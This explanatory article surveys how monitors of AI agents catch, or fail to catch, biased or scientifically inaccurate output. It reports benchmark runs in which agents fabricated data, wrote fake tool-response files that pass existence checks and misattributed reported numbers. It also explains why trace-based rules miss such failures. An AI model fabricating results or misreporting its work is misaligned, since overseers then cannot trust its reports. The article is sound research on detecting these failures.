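# Detecting biased or scientifically inaccurate output from AI agents without predefined threat patterns

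## What agent monitors check, and which failures they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as searching the web, running code, querying a database or editing files, and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies and laboratories use agents to repair software, sort job applications, analyse data and write research reports, often with nobody watching the individual steps. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous, goal-oriented system that uses a language model as its central reasoning engine and acts with limited human intervention.

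Because agents act on real files and accounts, their operators usually run a monitor alongside them, which is a program or model that reads what the agent does and flags a step, blocks it or asks a person to review it. Most monitors borrow their approach from computer security and look for threat patterns, which are descriptions written in advance of problems such as a leaked password or a forbidden command. An agent can avoid every threat pattern and still produce a false scientific claim or a biased judgement about a person. Researchers disagree about how well any monitor could detect these failures.

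A monitor works from the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. What a trace contains depends on where the operator places the recorders. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of the company's agent product, lists network activity recorded at a firewall, data about each request to the model and its response, and every tool call. An investigator can use these logs to reconstruct where the agent connected and what it tried to change, but they don't record whether the agent's final report is true.

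### How a rule-based monitor works

Each rule in a rule-based monitor names an event, a condition and a response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing such rules and illustrates it with a payment. A user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule's event is a call to the transfer tool, so the monitor holds the call and checks the condition, which is that the recipient is not a verified family member. If Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the money is sent. If the condition is true, the monitor carries out the response, which is to pause the agent and ask the user to confirm.

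In the paper's notation, a rule is a triple (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of predicates (functions that return true or false), and E is a sequence of responses. The rule fires when η occurs and every predicate in P returns true for the user's request and the trace so far. The event can be a planned action, a change in the agent's surroundings, or the end of the task. The monitor can respond by stopping the run, asking the user, carrying out an action that the rule's author chose beforehand, or having the agent's own model re-examine its plan.

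Hand-written rules work well for hazards that somebody can name, and they add little overhead. In a test covering 25 kinds of vulnerability, they intercepted over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe runs. For a robot-controlling agent, they reduced the share of instructions carried out in a category about breaking and dropping things from 78.57% to zero. The agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds, while the coding agent's runs averaged 25.4 seconds.

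Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a handful of examples. For risks such as the deletion of critical configuration files, some of those rules recognised only the files and folders named in the examples and let through similar ones. They acknowledge that new kinds of risk still need additional rules.

### A monitor in commercial use

Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened for public preview in June, lets software teams use coding agents for tasks such as sorting bug reports and updating documentation. The agent can only read the project. Its proposed changes go into a holding area, where a separate job inspects them before a third job with write permission applies them.

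GitHub's documentation page *Threat Detection* lists three categories of threat that the inspecting job checks for by default: prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted in text the agent reads; leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys; and malicious patches, which are code changes that introduce a vulnerability or a backdoor. The job returns a record with one true-or-false field for each category and a list of reasons, and a single "true" blocks the output.

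A language model does this inspection, by default the same one that powers the agent. It reads the proposed changes together with the workflow's stated purpose, so it can recognise a backdoor whose exact wording nobody has seen before. GitHub also runs a simpler check that compares the names of changed files with a list of protected files and by default requests human review if any match. Both checks are predefined, since the first gives the model a fixed set of questions to work out answers to and the second uses a fixed list of names. None of the questions covers a false sentence in a documentation update. Users can add their own instructions, but GitHub's examples are for detecting other security flaws, such as unsafe database queries.

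These gaps follow from the threat GitHub's engineers had in mind. They assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, or misuse the channels it has, and they built defenses against that. For the same reason, they let teams cap the number of changes in one run and filter web addresses out of the agent's text.

Broader threat lists do include wrong content. Zhang and colleagues sort threats to applications built on language models into fourteen categories. Nearly all concern attacks and leaks, but the thirteenth, "Misinformation", covers inaccurate, biased or misleading output. They propose mostly indirect signals for detecting it: whether facts on the topic change quickly, whether the wording is more certain than the evidence, and whether concrete claims carry a valid citation. Because a claim can pass all these checks and still be wrong, they are not enough to establish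 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also suggest having a second model check claims against a trusted collection of documents, which helps only where one exists. A catalogue from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, also links the monitoring of running agents to the threat of "confident hallucination and fabricated facts", and describes such errors as hard to catch because the model presents them so fluently.

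### Failures of content

A content failure is a defect in what an agent says or concludes, rather than in what it does to files, accounts or systems. Two invented cases show how rules about actions miss such a defect.

An agricultural institute asks a research agent to test a program that recognises leaf disease in photographs, and to report how well it works on farms not represented in its training data. The agent finds that the program is right 94.1% of the time on new photographs from the farms that supplied the training data, and 81.3% of the time on photographs from other farms. Its report wrongly gives 94.1% as the accuracy on other farms.

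Suppose a hospital uses an agent to screen applications for a laboratory technician's post. The agent reads one applicant's CV and the job description, then sends a polite rejection saying that the applicant has good qualifications but limited recent bench experience for a role that requires independent work from the first week. The CV does show a fourteen-month gap, but the agent tends to let the same CV through when it has a different name at the top.

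The action rules would flag neither agent. The research agent read files it was allowed to read, ran ordinary analysis code and wrote one report in the right folder. It deleted nothing, contacted no strange address and exposed no password, so all three of GitHub's fields would correctly come back "false". Even a search of the logs for the figure 94.1 would succeed, because the agent did measure it. The screening agent opened two documents and filled in one form, and its note contains no insult and refers to no social group.

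The AgentSpec language allows a rule that fires when an agent finishes, with any true-or-false function of the trace as its condition. Such a rule could check content, but somebody would still have to write a function that returns "true" for biased or scientifically inaccurate output and "false" for sound output.

How hard that is depends on the kind of failure, because each kind shows up against a different sort of record.

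| Kind of content failure | Invented example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The report blames a virus for a disease that a fungus causes | Ground truth: an independent record of the correct answer |
| Unsupported statement | The report adds that the program will work on tomato plants, which nobody tested | A search of the trace for evidence, which finds none; the statement may still turn out true |
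| Right number attached to the wrong thing | 94.1% given as the accuracy on unseen farms | Provenance: the link from the number to the experiment that produced it |
| Invalid method | The agent tunes the program on the unseen farms' photographs, then reports its accuracy on those same photographs | The steps of the analysis, read by someone who knows what they permit one to conclude |
| Skewed treatment of people or viewpoints | A rejection that depends on the applicant's name; a summary that gives one side's best arguments and the other side's worst | The agent's handling of comparable cases |

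The kinds of failure overlap. The sentence about 94.1% is false as well as misattributed, but it deserves its own row because the number and the experiment on unseen farms are both real, and only the connection between them is wrong. Some failures are much easier to detect. For example, a program can often expose a made-up reference by looking it up.

### Bias as a shift and bias as unfairness

People use the word "bias" both for a measurement and for a complaint. As a measurement, bias is a systematic shift in outputs caused by an attribute of the input. For the screening agent one could write it as

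shift = P(advance | name A, same CV) − P(advance | name B, same CV),

where P is the share of applications that the agent advances. If it advances 620 of 1,000 applications under one name and 550 of the same 1,000 under another, the shift is 7 percentage points.

Measuring a shift doesn't show whether it is unfair. The hospital wants a large shift between applicants who hold a required licence and applicants who lack one. Few people would defend a shift caused by a name. A shift caused by an employment gap is harder to judge, because the gap bears on recent practice but is also more common among people who have taken time off to care for children. Such a shift can be fair under one definition of fairness and unfair under another. Even measuring a shift takes more than one application, so auditors use paired tests, in which they run the same case twice with one attribute changed.

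Rule-writers have covered the kinds of bias they could list. The test set for AgentSpec's coding agent includes a category called "Code with bias issues", and the rules flagged 27 of its 30 cases. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing safety filters, pairs each of 12 settings where biased code could do harm, including hiring, credit and criminal justice, with each of 17 groups of people, to produce 204 written rules. Biased code may contain a visible line that, for example, subtracts points for membership of a group, but the hospital's rejection note has no such line.

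### Precision, recall and base rate

A monitor's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real failures that it flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that contain the failure.

Suppose the agricultural institute collects 1,000 agent reports, of which 50 contain a misattributed figure, a base rate of 5%. A monitor flags 80 reports, and 40 of those contain a misattributed figure. Its precision is 40/80, or 50%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. If only 5 of the 1,000 reports contained a misattributed figure, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch about 4 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 9%.

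Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the rules that o1 wrote for the robot agent. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is usually called recall, so these figures need some care.

### How often research agents misreport

No one has a trustworthy base rate for content failures across ordinary agent work, but *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) measures how often they occur under pressure. It contains 33 research tasks that an agent cannot honestly complete. One asks for a maintenance ranking of industrial machines from a sensor file that has column headings but no data. Another requires the agent to call a particular commercial model but doesn't supply the access key. The only correct response is to admit that the task can't be done as set, which the agent can do with a "quit" command.

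Seven models current in early 2026 each attempted all 33 tasks, for a total of 231 runs. Human graders found outright misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Including runs with unsound or incomplete work that fell short of misconduct raises the share to 34.2%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had one outright failure, GPT 5.2 had two, and Kimi 2.5 Pro had twelve. Results also varied greatly by type of trap. When a task had a constraint that couldn't be met, like the missing access key, 95.2% of runs had some integrity problem, but no model looked at test data or selected only its favourable metrics in the tasks designed to elicit those behaviours.

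Claude failed only once, on the empty sensor file. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named machines that did not exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. When Qwen3.5 had no access key, it delivered its analysis as though the call had gone through and wrote a fake response file, complete with a message identifier, which would have passed a check that only confirmed the file existed.

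Some of the undisclosed fabrication comes from the instructions. The standard prompt included lines forbidding the agents to stop or give up, even when data were missing. Yang and colleagues reran the three missing-data tasks with and without those lines, 63 runs each way. Without them, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%, but agents still produced synthetic data in 55.6% of runs, compared with 57.1% before, so the change was mostly in whether they disclosed it. The paper's abstract states that all seven models invented data throughout the missing-data tasks, but its run-by-run tables contradict this, as GPT 5.2 invented none in any of these reruns.

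Every task was a trap, so these rates are not base rates for everyday research. The sample is also small, with three tasks per type of trap, and Yang and colleagues did the grading themselves without measuring how far the graders agreed. The experiment still shows a limit of action rules, since some were in force throughout. The test software refused any shell command containing strings such as "sudo", "curl" or "ssh", and its file tools rejected paths outside the agent's own workspace, but inventing 2,400 rows of sensor readings breaks neither rule. Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the grading by giving a language model each task's checklist along with the final report or the full trace, but its accuracy stayed below 85%.

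## The case for turning content errors into rules

The agricultural institute's monitor missed the misreported 94.1% because nobody had written a rule for that kind of mistake. People who favour rules think someone could write one for this or any other content failure once they understood it well enough to name a record that would expose it. A program could then compare every new output with that record, at almost no cost and with the same result each time.

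Psychologists had programs like this before language models could write papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the numbers in agent-written papers, describes two of them. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. When researchers ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values, about half the papers had at least one that didn't match its test statistic. The GRIM test looks for impossible averages. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their total is a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05 and cannot be 3.47. Neither test requires any knowledge of psychology, but both check only whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other, so an invented experiment with consistent numbers passes.

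### Checking that references exist

Made-up references suit a rule well because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and large catalogues list most existing works. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by matching titles. A program extracts the title from each reference and looks for it in a combined copy of two catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepts close matches, so a misspelled title doesn't count as made up. This step matched 95.1% of references.

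Many of the rest were news articles and other non-academic sources, or titles that the program had extracted badly. A small language model removed the non-academic items and re-extracted the remaining titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The program then looked up the titles that were still unmatched in Google Scholar.

Even after all this, an unmatched title may not be invented, because authors have always cited obscure works and made typing errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use, treated it as background error, and counted only the excess, without labeling individual references as fake. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in peer-reviewed biomedical articles and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository of social science and law papers. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four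 collections they studied.

An identifier makes the search more direct. Many references include a DOI, a permanent code registered for one publication, or a PubMed identifier, which serves the same purpose in biomedicine. A program can fetch the record for that code and compare its title with the cited one. If the titles differ, the writer may just have copied the wrong code, so the program should also search for the cited title elsewhere before treating the reference as fabricated.

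A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University used identifiers to audit 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, published between January 2023 and March 2026. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), their rule-based tool checked 21.6 million references that had a DOI and flagged 1,135 of them, about one in 19,000, across 619 papers. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flags and confirmed 85.8%. The share of papers affected rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026.

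Its recall is less certain, and a comparison of two biomedical audits suggests that identifier checks miss many fabricated references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), the earlier of the two, covered 2.5 million medical papers. According to HealthDay, it found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, or about 0.004%. Columbia Nursing puts the peak, in early 2026, at about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.015% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is about eighteen times even that peak rate. The samples differ, and the excess that Zhao and colleagues counted may include some careless errors. But much of the gap probably comes from the identifier requirement, which excluded 23% of references from the medical audit, because an invented reference is presumably more likely than a real one to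 lack a genuine identifier.

The catalogues can also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors copied could pass as real. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations, with no publication behind them.

The errors are also changing. The newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, according to an analysis summarised in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. In the same article, Topaz points out that fabricated references in published papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

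Citations of real sources that don't support the claim are a harder problem, because a rule that only checks whether a source exists will pass them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced, on research questions. Giving the model web search cut the rate of references that failed an existence check from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims unsupported by their sources fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common and harder to detect, and say that reliable methods are still under development.

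### Tracing a number to its experiment

When an agent runs its own experiments, its output can also be checked against its result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the files from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's work) first checked each of the 135 submissions for integrity, and only 21 passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on none.

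In the judge's detailed records, the paper's description failed to match the code in 52% of the checks on that point, and numbers failed the traceability checks 38% of the time. Checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1% of the time, which suggests that "fabrication", the word commentators tend to use for such failures, is the wrong description. In a typical case, the paper claimed 400 rounds of training and the logs showed 320.

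Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files with a different meaning, and six had no source there. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values reported as the wrong thing.

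The most obvious rule is to check whether a reported number occurs anywhere in the agent's files. That rule accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because result files contain so many values that almost any short decimal turns up somewhere. When the researchers altered reported numbers to make them wrong, about 88% still matched a value in the files.

### Context scores and decoy values

Their own checker compares the words around a number with the words around its possible source. For each number in the paper, it collects the content words from the surrounding 160 characters, or from the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the result files for values that round to the same figure, and collects the words in each value's label and file name. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because the agent could have typed a number there that no experiment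 produced.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set around a matching entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| is how many words the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is how many different words they contain between them. Long, generic labels score poorly because their extra words enlarge the denominator. The program takes the best-scoring entry and requires a score of at least 0.12.

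In one paper, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" gave 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting, at 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

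A high score can still be a coincidence, especially when a file holds many similar results under similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates

p = (1 + b) / 11,

where b is the number of decoys that score at least as well as the real value, and certifies the number only if p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the real value has to beat all of them.

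The two tests catch different errors. On the hand-labelled numbers, the context score raised precision from 77% to 92%, and adding decoys did not raise it further. On numbers the researchers had deliberately made wrong, decoys cut the share wrongly certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers had fixed its settings before labelling anything. On submissions set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. However, both annotators belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

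The checker is precise, but it certifies only about 23% of reported results, and most of the others are also sound. Annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample. A monitor that flagged every uncertified number would therefore raise more false alarms than correct ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the checker to clear numbers and sending the rest to a person.

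A certified number can still be wrong when two experiments have similar names. Suppose the agricultural institute's agent reports 94.1% accuracy on unseen farms, but its file lists 0.941 under "accuracy", "known" and "farms". The passage has eight content words, two of which appear in the entry's labels. The two sets contain nine different words, so the score is 2 / (√9 × √8), or about 0.24, twice the threshold. The checker would certify the misattributed figure unless a decoy also matched. It would never compare the passage with the correct entry, 0.813 under "accuracy", "unseen" and "farms", because that value doesn't match.

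### Comparisons with language models

A language model can do the same job by reading the evidence. For each number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. They compared the model with the checker on 129 numbers that they hadn't used for tuning. Annotators had traced 94 of these.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Precision | Share of traceable numbers found |
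|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

On this sample, the rule was no more precise than the language model and found far fewer of the traceable numbers. Even the 54% is inflated, because the researchers deliberately included extra certified numbers in the sample. Across all the numbers in the papers, the checker finds roughly a third of the traceable ones.

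The checker let fewer errors through in total, accepting seven of the 53 unsupported numbers in the full labelled set, while Claude accepted 19. It also costs nothing to rerun, gives the same answer every time and shows which entry it relied on. Claude's results depended partly on the checker, whose search selected the entries Claude read.

Judging whole papers with a language model adds another uncertainty, because the results can depend on which model is the judge. *Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra as its official judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and grading criteria, it passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. Their verdicts matched on 22 of the 30. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation explains little of the difference.

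Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to distinguish favouritism from chance. The two set-ups also differed in the software around the model, which may explain some of the gap.

Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, even though the official judge had rated Opus 5.5 about as highly as Sol. The judge applied only about 2.4 number-tracing criteria per paper, while the checker goes through every decimal and percentage with at least two significant digits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may report its headline numbers correctly and the rest less carefully, though they would need more labelled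 examples to confirm this.

### Requiring evidence before a claim enters the report

Rules can also act earlier, keeping a claim out of the report until there is evidence for it. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) built a research system with two gates that do this. One, an approval gate, requires a written contract before an experiment runs. The contract must name the run, the files it must produce and the measurements it must record. The gate rejects vague entries such as "TBD".

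After the experiment, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments. The gate checks that the run exists, has the status "finished" and includes the required files. If the contract sets ranges for the measurements, the gate also checks that the logged values fall within them.

Chen compared three versions of the system on eight tasks. An agent with only instructions to criticise its own work reported success on all eight, but Chen could verify none. With the verification gate alone, two tasks still failed verification. With both gates, seven passed and the approval gate stopped the eighth before it ran. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use this result to argue for checks that the model being checked cannot write.

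Eight tasks make a very small test, and the comparison is biased towards the gates. The agent without gates didn't have to log its work in MLflow, so it scored zero partly because the log was missing.

In Chen's published procedure, the verification gate also never compares the logged measurement with the number in the report. It only checks whether the measurement is within the permitted range. One of Chen's own examples of the problem, a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the results file has 76.2%, would pass if 76.2% was within that range. The gates establish that an experiment was completed, but a rule like Alfaqeeh and colleagues' would still be needed to connect its results to the text.

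### A valid call with the wrong contents

All these rules rely on the error leaving a mismatch between two records. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested an error that looks normal to a monitor. The agents answered questions using simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Gurram's software intercepted the first tool call in a run and replaced one argument with another valid one, so a request for London's weather might become one for Manchester's. The tool returned its usual data for the new argument, and the agent carried on.

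Because the tools were simulators, Gurram could work out the correct result for each task and build a strict validator to check runs against it. The validator, which uses no language model, counts a run as correct only if the agent used the right tools with the right arguments, made the right changes to any stored data, and gave an answer whose values were all supported by the correct tool results.

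Gurram ran seven models on the same tasks with and without the altered argument, giving 1,085 pairs of runs. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the agent's calls ran without technical errors after the change, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city or patient and repeat the call correctly.

Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that could withhold the agent's answer. One rule withheld the answer after a second failed tool call, and another did so if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per trace.

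The rule about failed calls fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with an altered argument, and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the alteration. The altered calls were valid, so the rule had nothing to detect. The rule about numbers has the same weakness as searching an agent's files for a reported value. Manchester's temperature appears in a tool result, so an answer that gives it as London's would pass.

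### Abstaining at random

Most of the monitor's apparent benefit came simply from withholding answers, which reduces the number of wrong ones even when the choice is random. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, as scored by a crude text-matching method. Withholding the same proportion at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, which accounts for about 19 of the 23 percentage points.

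A fair test therefore compares a monitor with random abstention at the same rate. The strict validator could score 475 tasks, and GPT-4o-mini without the monitor got about 70% of them wrong. The monitor abstained on 186 of these tasks, including 100 that the model got wrong. A random 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall may come from variation between runs, since GPT-4o-mini gives different results on about 15% of tasks when run twice. The result still gives no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

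The models in this study, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, are all old, and today's agents would probably make fewer errors. Gurram's test software also hid the exact arguments that each tool expected, which caused many failed calls. When Gurram showed these arguments to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. But the rule failed for a reason that applies to any model. A well-formed request about the wrong city doesn't break a rule about format.

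The same study gives some support to rules, because its validator is itself a set of rules. The validator catches the wrong city because it has a record of the call the agent should have made. Gurram had to repair that record first, because the benchmark's stored sequence of calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks. Nobody has such a record in ordinary use, but the user's request can sometimes replace it. Gurram suggests comparing the city or patient in a tool call with the one the user named. In a replay, this check separated altered runs from normal ones, though partly because of how Gurram had created the errors.

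Another rule worked well on agents that reported a tool's result without having used any tool. It flags traces that contain no tool output but end in an answer that claims some. Measured against an LLM judge's labels, its precision was 96.4% and its recall was 66.3%. Most of these cases occurred because the test software let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. An engineer who knows this can easily add a rule that rejects such answers.

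### Which errors become rules

A content error can become a rule when there is a separate record to compare the output with, such as a catalogue of publications, a labelled results file, a log of tool calls or the user's request. The rule cannot verify anything missing from that record. If an agent works out a number while writing and never saves it, the checker has nothing to trace it to, even if the number is right. For the hospital's screening agent, no file lists the decision each applicant should have received, so such a rule has nothing to compare the rejection with.

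People also write these rules only after they have identified a type of error, and until then those errors get through. The catalogues existed long before language models, but researchers began checking millions of references against them only once invented references were appearing in print. Searching an agent's files for a reported value makes sense if agents mostly invent numbers, but it took 256 hand-labelled examples to show that they more often misattribute real ones.

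The delay may be acceptable for common, repetitive mistakes, since one rule can then check millions of outputs. But relying on rules requires that somebody can eventually express each new failure as a condition on the trace. According to an impossibility theorem, this can't be done for some kinds of failure.

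## The case that rules over a trace cannot express these failures

A rule for a trace monitor is a function that takes the record of one run and returns "flag" or "pass", so two runs that leave the same record get the same verdict. Most arguments that rules will never catch certain content failures, however many rules people write, depend on this fact.

### The same trace in two different worlds

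Suppose the agricultural institute asks an agent which of two fungicides protects wheat better. The agent opens a spreadsheet of field trials, finds an average yield of 6.2 tonnes per hectare with product X and 5.1 with product Y, and reports that X works better. The report is accurate if the field workers labelled the plots correctly, but false if they swapped the labels. The trace is the same in both cases, so any rule applied to it gives the wrong verdict in one of them.

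Let A(t, w) be 1 if the report in trace t is accurate in world w, and 0 if it isn't. A monitor computes M(t), which doesn't depend on w. Whenever A(t, w₁) = 1 and A(t, w₂) = 0, M(t) must be wrong in either w₁ or w₂. This holds for any function M of the trace, so a more capable monitor has the same problem.

Despite this argument, a rule over the trace can still give the right verdicts in the actual world. For example, a rule containing a list of capital cities can catch an agent that names the wrong capital, even though the trace is its only input. But nobody could have compiled that list by studying traces. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) similarly argues that, when training a model, the same output could turn out to be an error or a fact, and the training data may not determine which. The difficulty is therefore getting knowledge of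 the world into the monitor.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to record more. If the workers had photographed the plot labels and the agent had loaded the photographs, the traces would have differed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of rules for catching harmful sequences of tool calls, concludes that the rules' value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

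A monitor can also look up a claim in a source, as the reference checkers do. It then computes M(t, s), where s is the content of the source, and the same argument applies to the pair (t, s). If the institute's trial database repeats the swapped labels, consulting it won't reveal the swap.

Human fact-checkers have the same limitation. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites an ethnography which found that checkers compare a claim with a web of accepted sources, not directly with the world. This usually works well enough to be worth doing. The survey criticizes many automated checkers for returning a verdict without recording which document they based it on, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer.

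Some inaccuracies also leave evidence in the trace. The agent that misreported its accuracy on unseen farms had the correct figure in its own files. The identical-traces argument doesn't apply to that error, because an accurate report would have left a different trace.

### Equal treatment as a relation between runs

Bias is also difficult to detect because, even if a monitor has every fact about a loan applicant, one run does not show whether the agent would have treated someone else differently.

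The theory comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. One example is a policy that forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops the program if it tries to send a message in the "file read" state.

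Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy P exactly only if P has the form

P(S) is true if and only if P̂(t) is true for every t in S,

where S is the set of all runs the system can produce and P̂ is a test on a single run. A violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps, and no later step may be able to undo it.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a policy of this form a trace property. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole systems are permitted. They give the example of a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. A slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast, so no test on that run alone can show whether the system meets the requirement.

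Equal treatment is also a hyperproperty. Suppose a bank's agent handles two applications for a €10,000 loan. Both applicants earn €3,000 a month and owe €5,000, and their files differ only in the name. The agent approves the first and declines the second. The bank's policy is

for all t and t′ in S: if facts(t) = facts(t′), then decision(t) = decision(t′),

where facts(t) stands for the financial details that the bank allows to matter.

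The first run could have come from a bank that approves everyone with these finances, and the second from a bank that declines them all. Each run is compatible with equal treatment, and only the two together violate it. A rule that passes both runs misses the violation, and a rule that flags either one would also flag a bank that treats everyone alike. A single run also cannot show that the bank complies, because the decision on the other applicant is still unknown.

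*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that any monitor that reads agent runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of a relational policy like this one.

### Giving the monitor a second run

Clarkson and Schneider also show a way around the problem. They call a policy k-safety if k runs are always enough to prove a violation. For any such policy, one can run k copies of the system side by side, treat the combined record as a single trace, and check it with an ordinary rule. Equal treatment needs two copies, and the rule flags any pair of applications with the same financial facts but different decisions. Rules can therefore express this kind of bias, provided the record contains both runs.

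The second run may already be in the bank's logs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta et al., 2025) proposes monitors that read a long sequence of decisions and raise an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. This works only if the sequence includes a comparable applicant. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) lets the monitor construct a missing trace while it runs. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) surveys monitors that estimate fairness statistics over a sequence of decisions.

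Xin Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether language models used as monitors could recognise sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Every answer in the test agreed with the user, as an honest model's answer also would when the user is right. Given one transcript, the monitors did no better than chance, and asking them to imagine a second run didn't help. Most did much better when given an actual second run, in which the user took the opposite view, and a rule for comparing the two.

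A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the bank's agent might decline an application and then approve an exact copy of it. The rule for pairs would raise false alarms on such an agent, so equal treatment has to be stated as a claim about probabilities. Xin Xu proves that no finite number of runs can establish a violation with certainty if the outputs possible under one condition are also possible under the other.

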